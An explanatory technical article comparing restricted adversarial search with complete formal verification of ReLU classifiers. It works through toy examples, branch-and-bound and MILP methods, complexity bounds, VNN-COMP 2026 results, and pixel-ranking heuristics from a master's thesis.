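# Restricted adversarial search and complete verification of neural networks: what is lost by varying only some inputs

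## What do adversarial search and formal verification each establish?

Small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even when a person would not notice them. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples and have two main ways of checking for them. An adversarial search tries altered inputs, usually following the network's gradients, until one makes the network fail. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no input in a stated set makes the network fail.

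Search usually takes less computation than verification. Varying only some of the input values, perhaps 5 of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, can reduce the computation further, but it leaves almost all of the permitted inputs unexamined. This hardly matters if the search finds a failure. If it finds none, someone has to decide how much weight to give that result and whether to spend the extra computation on a verifier that covers the rest.

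### Classifiers, margins and regions

Much of the research on verification concerns ReLU classifiers. Such a network takes a list of d numbers, called input dimensions, such as pixel colour values or sensor readings, and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer skips the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's output. Because ReLU is linear except at zero, the whole network computes a function made of linear pieces, which exact verification methods exploit.

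The margin m is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Here, a margin of zero or less counts as a failure, as in *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) let an exact tie pass in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

A property must hold over a specified set of inputs, called its region. The region is usually every input x' within a distance ε of some original input x. Under the ℓ∞ distance, each dimension may change by up to ε independently of the others, so the region is a box. Under the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε, so the region is a ball. A single pixel may then change by ε if no others change, but if all 784 pixels change equally, each may change by at most ε/28. The network is locally robust at x if m(x') > 0 for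 every x' in the region. A counterexample is an x' in the region with m(x') ≤ 0.

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write a property of a network as an implication: if the input lies in a set X, then the output lies in a set Y. The robustness of an image classifier is one such property, and so is a rule that a controller must never recommend a turn under certain conditions.

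A toy network with two inputs keeps the arithmetic small enough to do by hand. Its margin is

m(x1, x2) = 1 − 0.4·x1 − 3·max(0, x2 − 0.5).

The original input is (0, 0), and x1 and x2 may each range over [−1, 1], which is the ℓ∞ region with ε = 1. A ReLU classifier with two hidden units, h1 = max(0, x1 + 1) and h2 = max(0, x2 − 0.5), has this margin if the correct class scores 1.4 − 0.4·h1 − 3·h2 and the only other class always scores 0.

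At the original input the margin is 1. Raising x1 lowers it slowly and steadily. Raising x2 has no effect until x2 passes 0.5, then lowers the margin steeply. The minimum over the region is therefore at the corner (1, 1), where m = 1 − 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.9. The network is not locally robust, and (1, 1) is a counterexample.

### One counterexample against any number of failed searches

A single counterexample disproves the property, and checking it takes one run of the network. The annual competition for verification tools relies on this. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool that reported it supplies a valid counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 competition tightened the check by requiring the submitted input to lie inside the region with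 no tolerance. A tolerance would enlarge the region, so one tool could prove the original property while another reported a counterexample just outside the original region, and both would count as right.

A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists, and *SoundnessBench* shows how often a strong search can miss one. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, to misclassify a total of 260 chosen points while resisting attack everywhere else in the allowed region. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard search, which repeatedly steps along the gradient of the loss and moves back into the region whenever it leaves. They ran PGD from 1,000 random starting points with 5,000 steps each, and also used AutoAttack, a suite that combines several attack strategies. The attacks failed to find the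 counterexample in 206 of the 260 cases.

These attacks could vary every input dimension. They failed because the pockets of misclassified inputs were tiny. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input, in regions with ε of 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. Because the networks are artificial, the experiment can't be used to estimate how often ordinary networks have failures that attacks miss. But it does show that a failed search, however long, doesn't prove that there are no misclassified inputs.

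### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier takes a network and a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it returns "holds" only when the property holds. It is complete if it is sound and, given enough time, returns a correct "holds" or "violated" on every instance in the class of networks it handles. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2025) describes a verifier as a function that returns 1 (proved), −1 (counterexample found) or 0 (inconclusive), and a complete verifier as one that never returns 0.

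An incomplete verifier is sound but may return "unknown". It computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region, and if that bound is positive, the property holds. The usual cause of an "unknown" is a loose bound. Suppose the true minimum margin is 0.2, but the verifier can only show that the margin stays above −0.1. The property holds, but the verifier cannot prove it. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state, and *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) traces it to the conservative way verifiers enclose a network's possible outputs. Loose bounds are faster to compute, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes in comparing incomplete methods with complete ones. When the bound is inconclusive, a complete verifier continues, typically by branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately.

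A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. De Palma and Urban observe that modern verifiers are routinely run under time limits, because their worst-case running time is exponential, and that a verifier stopped at its limit is in effect no longer complete. On a large network, a complete verifier may therefore also return "unknown", though unlike an incomplete one, it would eventually reach an answer with more time.

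A proof method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true (*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). Papers on search apply these terms differently. Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, call their search algorithm sound but not complete, while Szász and colleagues class heuristic search as complete but not sound. Both descriptions are correct because they concern different statements.

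Das and Mohalik treat their algorithm as a way to prove that a network is unsafe. Every counterexample it returns is genuine, so it is sound, but it may find none when one exists, so it is incomplete. Szász and colleagues treat the search as a way to prove that a network is safe, and they count a network as safe whenever the search finds no counterexample. This makes the search complete, because every safe network is counted as safe, but unsound, because some unsafe ones are too.

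A verifier is meant to prove that a property holds. A search that answers only "violated" or "unknown" never proves this, so as a verifier it is trivially sound and maximally incomplete.

A verification method can be sound in this sense even if a program that implements it is not. When Zhou and colleagues ran established verifiers on their planted counterexamples, two of the strongest tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, wrongly reported some of the properties as proved. A shared software library had mishandled one type of layer, and its developers have since fixed the error. Such errors have become rare in the best tools, but they still occur. For the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances, and 94 for NeuralSAT, which solved 2,637.

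Szász and colleagues point out that a proof may not hold for the deployed network. The proof normally concerns the network as a function on exact real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the precision and the order of additions can change the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double. The researchers built networks in which such details of the hardware and software trigger hidden behaviour, and every verifier they tested missed it. A counterexample confirmed on the deployed system avoids this problem, but it shows only that one input fails.

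### The restricted region

Let S be the set of input dimensions that a search may vary. The restricted region is the part of the full region in which every other dimension keeps its original value:

B_S(x, ε) = { x' : ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, and x'ᵢ = xᵢ for every i outside S }.

De Palma and Urban use this definition with the ℓ∞ distance, and it works equally well with ℓ2. The choice of distance affects what is lost by restricting the search. Under ℓ2, all dimensions share one perturbation budget, so fixing some leaves more for the others, whereas ℓ∞ limits each dimension separately, so fixing some does not let the others change more.

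Every point of the restricted region also lies in the full region, so a counterexample in the restricted region is also a counterexample for the full region. But a proof that the restricted region contains no counterexample does not cover points where some dimension outside S has changed. In the toy network, if S = {1}, only x1 may change, and the restricted region is a line segment across the square. The margin on this segment never falls below 0.6, so a complete verifier would correctly report that the property holds there, even though it is false over the whole square.

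The example also shows that a search over the segment can fail either because it misses an adversarial input on the segment or because the segment contains none. A better search helps only in the first case, since even a perfect search along x1 would never reach (1, 1).

### Two reasons to restrict

Whether restricting the search loses anything depends on the reason for the restriction. It may be a shortcut, where the property covers all input dimensions but the search varies only a few of them to try to find a failure sooner. In that case, if the search finds no failure, whether the property holds is still mostly unresolved.

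Restricting which inputs vary may also be part of the property. An engineer may want to know what happens when one sensor drifts and the others read correctly, or when somebody alters a particular patch of an image. The restricted region is then the full region for that property, so a complete verifier that covers it determines whether the property holds. Ladner and colleagues describe two competition benchmarks with such properties. One, from Collins Aerospace, uses networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings over time. Its robustness properties let between 2 and 16 inputs change, by 5% to 40%. The other uses VGGNET-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its properties allow changes to as little as one randomly chosen pixel or as many as all 150,528 input values.

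Verification restricted to B_S is complete if the property concerns only B_S, but not if B_S is a shortcut for checking a larger region. The computation is the same in both cases, and only the claim drawn from the result differs. If the property specifies in advance a single pixel that may vary, a proof about that pixel is enough. Few-pixel robustness requires that no change to at most t pixels, wherever they lie, alters the classification. Proving it means covering every possible choice of pixels, so a proof for one choice is far from sufficient.

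Joshua Smith's master's thesis at Utah State University, *Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), ranked input dimensions by how much they seemed to contribute to a classification and let a search vary only the top few. He found this useful for speeding up the search, but concluded that it "does introduce problems with the completeness of the algorithm". He therefore recommended dimension reduction as an optimisation, followed by a more complete formal method if the faster search finds no counterexample.

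"More complete" is loose wording, since a verifier is either complete for a class of networks or not. Freezing dimensions is also not the only source of incompleteness. Smith built his search on DLV (Deep Learning Verifier), an existing tool that tries a discrete set of changes to the input, and he notes that its guarantee covers only those changes. The search can therefore miss a counterexample that requires changing a frozen dimension or that lies between two of the values tried. Unfreezing the remaining dimensions would fix only the first problem, so an adequate fallback must also cover the values in between. Smith's experiments with the ranking measured how quickly the search found its first adversarial example and what that example was like. They did not count the counterexamples that the restriction missed, so his warning is an inference from how the search is restricted and doesn't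 show how often the loss matters.

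## How does a complete verifier reach a verdict, and what does it cost?

A search runs the network on one input at a time, so it always leaves untested inputs between the ones it has tried. A complete verifier covers those too by computing with whole sets of inputs.

### Bounding the margin over a region

The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range. In the toy network, x1 and x2 both range over [−1, 1]. The first hidden unit, h1 = max(0, x1 + 1), has an input in [0, 2]. This input is never negative, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and the unit is called active. The second unit, h2 = max(0, x2 − 0.5), has an input in [−1.5, 0.5] and an output in [0, 0.5]. Its input can have either sign, so the unit is called ambiguous. A unit whose input is never positive is called inactive and always outputs 0. The margin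 is 1.4 − 0.4·h1 − 3·h2, so it is at least 1.4 − 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.9.

Interval arithmetic often gives loose bounds because it ignores which values can occur together. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives the example of a small network that outputs the larger of two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. The network computes max(0, x) + max(0, y − x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum by 2. The true output never exceeds 1, because the terms cannot both equal 1 at once: the first does so only when x = 1, and the second only when x = 0.

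Linear bound propagation keeps more of this information by carrying formulas in the inputs through the network instead of plain ranges. An active ReLU leaves the formula unchanged and an inactive one replaces it with zero. For an ambiguous ReLU, whose input z ranges from some l < 0 to some u > 0, the verifier traps the bent graph of max(0, z) between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

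max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. In the example, z = y − x ranges over [−1, 1]. Hjort and Rezine take λ = ½, so max(0, y − x) lies between (y − x)/2 and (y − x + 1)/2. Adding x cancels part of the −x term and puts the output between (x + y)/2 and (x + y + 1)/2, which lowers the output's upper bound from 2 to 1.5.

Verifiers differ in how they store and tighten these enclosures. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as it can. Koller and colleagues use zonotopes, each of which is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, with each vector multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. At an ambiguous ReLU with inputs in [−1, 1], their method replaces the unit with z/2 plus an unknown error between 0 and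 ½, which is another way to write the same pair of lines.

### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a queue of unsettled cases, which at first contains only the full input region. In the version Koller and colleagues describe, each round takes one case from the queue and computes an enclosure, a set that contains every output the network can produce for that case. If the enclosure contains no failure, the verifier closes the case. Otherwise it picks an extreme point of the enclosure, works out which input corresponds to that point, and runs the network on that input. If the network fails there, the verifier returns the input as a counterexample. If not, it splits the case and puts the parts back in the queue, after trimming away inputs that the enclosure has ruled out as failures. Once the queue is empty, the verifier has proved the property.

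For the toy network, the first bound is −0.9, which is inconclusive because it may be loose. It actually equals the true minimum, and testing the corner where the bound is lowest would find the counterexample at once. Hjort and Rezine suggest testing the middle of the region instead, which is simple and takes little computation. The margin at the middle, (0, 0), is 1, so a verifier that follows their suggestion has to split.

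Suppose the verifier splits at x2 = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. In the half with x2 ≤ 0.5, h2 is always 0 and the margin is 1 − 0.4·x1. Its minimum is 0.6, so the property holds there. In the half with x2 ≥ 0.5, both ReLUs are active and the margin is 2.5 − 0.4·x1 − 3·x2. This is linear, so its minimum is at a corner, (1, 1), where it equals −0.9. Running the network on (1, 1) confirms the failure, and the verifier returns "violated".

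Changing the coefficient 3 to 1 makes the margin 1.4 − 0.4·h1 − h2. The same interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.1. Because this bound is positive, the verifier has proved the property over the whole square without splitting.

### Splitting on inputs or on ReLUs

The cut at x2 = 0.5 divides an input's range and also fixes the state of a ReLU, because the second hidden unit in this network depends only on x2. Usually a ReLU depends on many inputs, so a verifier has to choose between splitting an input's range and splitting on a ReLU's state.

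Input splitting cuts the range of one input dimension, usually in half. It is simple because each part is a smaller box that the verifier can bound in the same way as the original. The bounds approach the true values as the boxes shrink, so if the minimum margin is positive, enough halvings will prove the property. If the minimum is exactly zero, the halving may never end. Hjort and Rezine show this difficulty with their two-input network and the property that the output never exceeds 1. After n halvings of x, with y still free to range over [0, 1], the upper bound on the slice next to x = 1 is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1). This is about 1.001 after ten halvings, and it never reaches 1. Proving the weaker property that the output stays below 1.01 would take only seven halvings on that side.

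ReLU splitting, also called neuron splitting, divides the inputs into those for which a chosen unit is active and those for which it is inactive, and handles each case separately. In the same example, if y ≥ x the second unit is active and the output is x + (y − x) = y. If y ≤ x the unit is inactive and the output is x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so one split completes the proof. In general, once every ambiguous ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear on the remaining inputs and a linear program finds the exact minimum. With k ambiguous ReLUs there are at most 2ᵏ such cases, so the splitting must end.

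The disadvantage is that the bounding method has to account for a condition such as y ≥ x, which cuts diagonally across the box. Many verifiers do this with linear programs that describe the whole network, or with more elaborate optimisation. Hjort and Rezine instead rotate the coordinates so that the cut becomes an ordinary limit on one new variable, and their linear programs involve only the inputs. On the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, their tool needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, an established tool that halves input ranges. They prove the method is sound but do not guarantee that it always terminates.

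Input splitting works well on ACAS Xu because those networks have only five inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes. Doing the same for a 784-pixel image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. A verifier could halve just one pixel's range, but that narrows only one of 784 contributions to the bound, so the bound usually barely changes. ReLU splitting avoids this problem because the number of cases depends on how many units are ambiguous, and a small input region leaves many units fixed from the start. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

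### The exact encoding

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) expresses the same case analysis as a single optimisation problem. For each ambiguous ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output h, the encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, along with four linear constraints:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·δ,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs (z, h) that the ReLU can produce. The rest of the network is already linear, so minimising the margin subject to these constraints gives its true minimum over the region, apart from rounding.

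In the toy network, only h2 needs such a variable, with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. Minimising 1 − 0.4·x1 − 3·h2 gives 0.6 with δ = 0 and −0.9 with δ = 1, the same two results as the split at x2 = 0.5.

A MILP solver first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that can be solved quickly. For a single ReLU, the largest h this allows is u·(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line from bound propagation. The solver then fixes the δ variables at 0 or 1, one by one, and discards branches whose bounds rule out a failure, so it normally doesn't try every combination. This is branch and bound again, and it works best when l and u are close to the true limits of z. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN combines a MILP formulation with tight limits from its own bound propagation.

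*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced another exact method, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent. The algorithm repairs these inconsistencies as it runs and splits on a ReLU only when it has to. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units each, for example that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

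### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. No known algorithm solves every instance of Boolean satisfiability in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

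The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, encodes satisfiability problems as verification problems. Its author, Edoardo Manino, generated 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer and one input per Boolean variable. In one possible encoding, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and the clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit max(0, c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Other units penalise inputs strictly between 0 and 1. With a suitable output condition, the network has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

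The number of inputs in this construction grows with the number of variables in the formula, so the construction does not rule out fast verification when only a few inputs vary. Researchers in parameterised complexity study how running time depends on one chosen quantity, here the number of inputs d.

A ReLU network divides its d-dimensional input space into pieces on which it is linear. With ℓ layers, of which the first ℓ − 1 contain at most n ReLUs each, the number of pieces is at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that lists the pieces and solves linear programs on each. If linear inequalities define the permitted inputs and outputs, the algorithm decides a property in time n^((ℓ−1)d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem.

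A frozen input is a constant, so d counts only the inputs that may vary. A single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs can create up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) pieces when all 784 pixels vary, but at most about 79 million when only five do. Restricting the inputs can therefore greatly reduce the worst-case work.

A better algorithm might keep d out of the exponent of n, for example by running in time 2ᵈ multiplied by a fixed polynomial. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives one for a different problem, deciding whether a ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. The 2025 paper shows that verification is unlikely to have one. Even for networks with a single hidden layer, deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in d, which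 is the standard evidence against fixed-parameter tractability. The paper also proves a lower bound under the exponential time hypothesis, which states that the satisfiability problem with three literals per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve the problem in time ρ(d)·N^o(d), where N is the size of the network's description and ρ is any function. The exponent must therefore grow at least in proportion to d, so listing the pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

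The proof encodes a graph problem in a network with few inputs. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, the problem is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The network has one input per colour, and the input's value selects a node. Groups of ReLUs form narrow spikes, so that each input adds at most 1 to the output, when it equals a node's value, and each pair of inputs adds at most 1, when their sum matches an edge. The node values are whole numbers chosen so that every pair has a different sum, which means a sum identifies its edge. The output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 exactly when such nodes exist, and otherwise it stays at least 1 lower. All the relevant inputs lie within a bounded range, so confining the inputs to a sufficiently large box would not make the problem easier.

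Depth is a separate source of difficulty. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. Few inputs therefore guarantee a manageable running time only when the network is also shallow. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, n^((ℓ−1)d) is about 10⁵¹.

### Running times in practice

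Current tools nevertheless solve ACAS Xu problems in seconds. When Katz and colleagues first posed these properties, verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and two other tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. This is consistent with the worst-case results, which show only that some networks are hard to verify. Bounding often settles most of the cases that an exhaustive method would have to list.

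In the competition's regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. α,β-CROWN solved all of the safeNLP instances and 91% of the rest. Difficulty is uneven across benchmarks, as shown below.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
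|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic networks) | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| ViT (images, transformer networks) | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
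| VGGNET-16 (images) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Seven image benchmarks account for 205 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved. The number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. Some two-input networks in the table have tens of millions of parameters, while the vision transformers, which are the hardest for this tool, have fewer than 80,000. The number of inputs is a better predictor but still unreliable, as VGGNET-16 shows, partly because some of its properties let only a few pixels change. The rates for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT exclude instances that a basic bounding method could prove, because the benchmark creators removed them.

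In a separate experiment on unfiltered test sets, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that had undergone certified training, which is designed to make robustness easier to prove. Each classifier had 10,000 robustness properties, one per test image, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (5%) timed out without a verdict. The rate ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% across models. The highest rate was for a wide network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 2/255. Its 1,433 timeouts used more than 16 days of running time.

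Timeouts on this scale can obscure which of two models is more robust. The verifier proved the wide network robust on 60.28% of the images, and a narrower network trained for the same ε robust on 66.04%. If every property that timed out were true, the figures would rise to 74.61% and 72.62%, and the order would reverse. A user with a fixed time limit therefore has to plan for "unknown" results, even from a complete verifier.

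### When a complete verifier is wrong

Verifiers sometimes return wrong verdicts because of rounding. If the toy network's coefficient were 1.2, the minimum margin would be exactly zero, which counts as a failure. A rounding error of one part in a quadrillion could then make the computed bound positive and produce a false "holds". A verifier can prevent this by always rounding its bounds outwards, and PyRAT's developers say their tool remains sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. Programming errors also cause wrong verdicts, as when a bug in the shared library led to the false proofs on *SoundnessBench*.

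The competition's 2026 rules allow no tolerance on a counterexample's input but some on its output. The organisers run the network on the submitted input in a fixed software environment and ignore any output the tool reported. If the resulting output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. If it violates the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers do not use its counterexample to penalise another tool for reporting "holds". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the reference run is also subject to rounding. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and "unknown" scores nothing.

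Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the regular track. The published count combines incorrect results with missing counterexamples, so it can't be read as a count of false proofs:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

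Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool submitted, which is a different fault from proving something false. The five tools without penalties include PyRAT and the runner-up, Vibecheck. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and it solved 3,108 instances.

A low count of penalised results is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because for most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance. A false "holds" is penalised only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the region, optimises from the most promising points, and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. This method is unsound, according to its own description, yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proved properties and penalised it for only two results.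 On the ViT benchmark, ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's creators had removed most instances with findable counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. The scoring cannot establish whether ACT's extra verdicts are right.

Some verifiers can already produce a proof that a separate program checks. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is to require such proofs for "holds" verdicts.

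## How does a search choose which input dimensions to vary, and what does it save?

Whether a restricted search finds a counterexample depends heavily on which input dimensions it varies. In the toy network, a search that varies only x2 can find one at (0, 1), where the margin is −0.5, but varying x1 alone can never reach one.

A 784-pixel image has far too many subsets of pixels to try them all, so a search needs a dimension ranking, a rule that orders the dimensions by how likely changing them is to produce a counterexample. Some searches rank the dimensions once, at the start, and others revise their choice of dimensions as they run.

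### Rankings made before the search starts

DLV ranks values by their distance from the average. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, compute the mean ā of all the values in a layer and give each value aᵢ the score

|aᵢ − ā|.

The search then varies the values with the highest scores, on the reasoning that extreme values carry the most explicit information about an image, so changing them is most likely to change its class. In most of the image experiments, the values are outputs of a hidden layer, not pixels. For MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, DLV selects up to 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. It then works backwards from the changed values to an image that would produce them.

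Smith describes the rule as it applies to the input itself, using the example of a photograph of a brown cat on a green field. The rule makes sense there because most pixels are grass, so the pixels furthest from the average belong to the cat. It makes less sense when the inputs have different units. If a network's inputs are the price of a house and several small numbers, such as how many rooms it has, the price always ranks first because it is the largest number. In the toy network, the rule can't be used to choose between the two inputs, because two numbers are always equally far from their average.

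Even on MNIST, where all inputs share a unit, the rule is biased because it ranks the bright pixels of the digit above the black pixels that make up most of the image. A search that varies only the bright pixels can erase parts of a 3, but it can't add the strokes that would turn it into an 8.

Smith's own rule, IntelliFeature, uses the training data instead. It averages all the training images of each class, then finds the wrong class whose average is closest to the image a. If c is that average, pixel i gets the score

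|cᵢ − aᵢ|.

The highest-ranked pixels are those where the image differs most from the average image of the nearest wrong class. (Smith's text ranks by the size of the difference, but his pseudocode omits the absolute value, so it would favour pixels that are brighter in the class average.) The rule assumes that an average is typical of its class and that adversarial examples tend to fall into the nearest wrong class. The first assumption is doubtful for varied classes. For example, averaging photographs of cars in many colours and positions gives a blur that resembles no particular car. IntelliFeature also ranks pixels without using the network, so two networks with the same training data get the same ranking even if they fail in different places.

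Gradient ranking uses the network to score each dimension by the size of the loss's partial derivative, |∂L/∂xᵢ|, which measures how quickly the loss changes when that input alone moves slightly. This ranking can miss the effects of larger changes. At the toy network's original input, the margin's derivative is −0.4 for x1 and 0 for x2, so the gradient ranks x1 first. But x2 is the only dimension that can cause a failure by itself. Its effect begins at 0.5, so the gradient at 0 does not reflect it.

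A saliency map is a more specific form of gradient ranking. The Jacobian-based saliency map algorithm (JSMA) picks a target class and looks for pixels that would raise the target's score while lowering the other classes' scores. It changes those pixels and repeats the calculation. Huang and colleagues found that JSMA succeeded on 99% of 500 random MNIST images and DLV, at its largest setting, on 98%. JSMA's adversarial examples were, on average, less than half as far from the originals as DLV's. But Huang and colleagues also found derivatives less effective than distance from the average for choosing DLV's hidden-layer values, so the usefulness of derivatives may depend on the search.

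Some rankings come from image processing. Smith describes a method by Wicker, Huang and others that uses the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), an algorithm that locates distinctive features such as corners. The search samples pixels near the strongest features more often. It needs no access to the network's weights, and according to Smith it finds adversarial examples faster than DLV. However, it works only on images and assumes that the network relies on the same features. A classifier that has learned to recognise boats by the water around them may be easiest to fool by changing a part of the image with few such features.

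The simplest option is to choose dimensions at random. This works well if many dimensions are useful and badly if only a few are. Random choice is also the natural control, since a ranking is worth computing only if it beats random order.

Smith made this comparison in a second experiment, using a variant of a one-step gradient attack that moves the top-ranked dimensions along the gradient and the rest at random. Gradient ranking kept the success rate highest on all three datasets as he reduced the share of dimensions that followed the gradient. IntelliFeature did about as well as random order, except on MNIST, where it did better. In five-minute runs on CIFAR-10, the framework built around this attack found 98,989 adversarial examples with gradient ranking, 12 with random order and 5 with IntelliFeature. The design favours gradient ranking because the attack moves the top-ranked dimensions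 along the gradient, but the result is still poor for IntelliFeature.

### DLV against IntelliFeature

Smith's first experiment had been more encouraging. He replaced DLV's selection rule with IntelliFeature, left the rest of the tool unchanged, and gave both versions the same images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs in 43 classes. He measured the time to the first adversarial example, its Euclidean distance from the original image, and the network's confidence in the wrong answer. Each pair of figures below gives DLV's average, then IntelliFeature's.

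| Dataset | Dimensions selected | Images | Time (seconds) | Distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 20 | 39 / 43 | 7.68 / 6.71 | 34% / 51% |
| MNIST | 10 | 50 | 689 / 620 | 7.75 / 5.85 | 44% / 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 50 | 852 / 694 | 6.11 / 5.80 | 47% / 45% |
| GTSRB | 5 | 50 | 825 / 152 | 4.01 / 6.02 | 48% / 54% |

IntelliFeature was 10% slower in the smallest test, 10% and 19% faster in the next two, and more than five times faster on traffic signs, but its adversarial examples for traffic signs were 50% further from the originals. Smith attributes this to repeated changes to the same few dimensions, which quickly move an image away from the original. On CIFAR-10, IntelliFeature lost its advantage in confidence. Smith reasons that a greyscale pixel can only get lighter or darker, so a change has a good chance of moving towards the other class, while a colour pixel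 can change in more ways.

Smith gives averages without any measure of spread. With 20 or 50 images, a few slow cases could account for differences of 10% or 20%, so only the traffic-sign result clearly favours IntelliFeature on speed.

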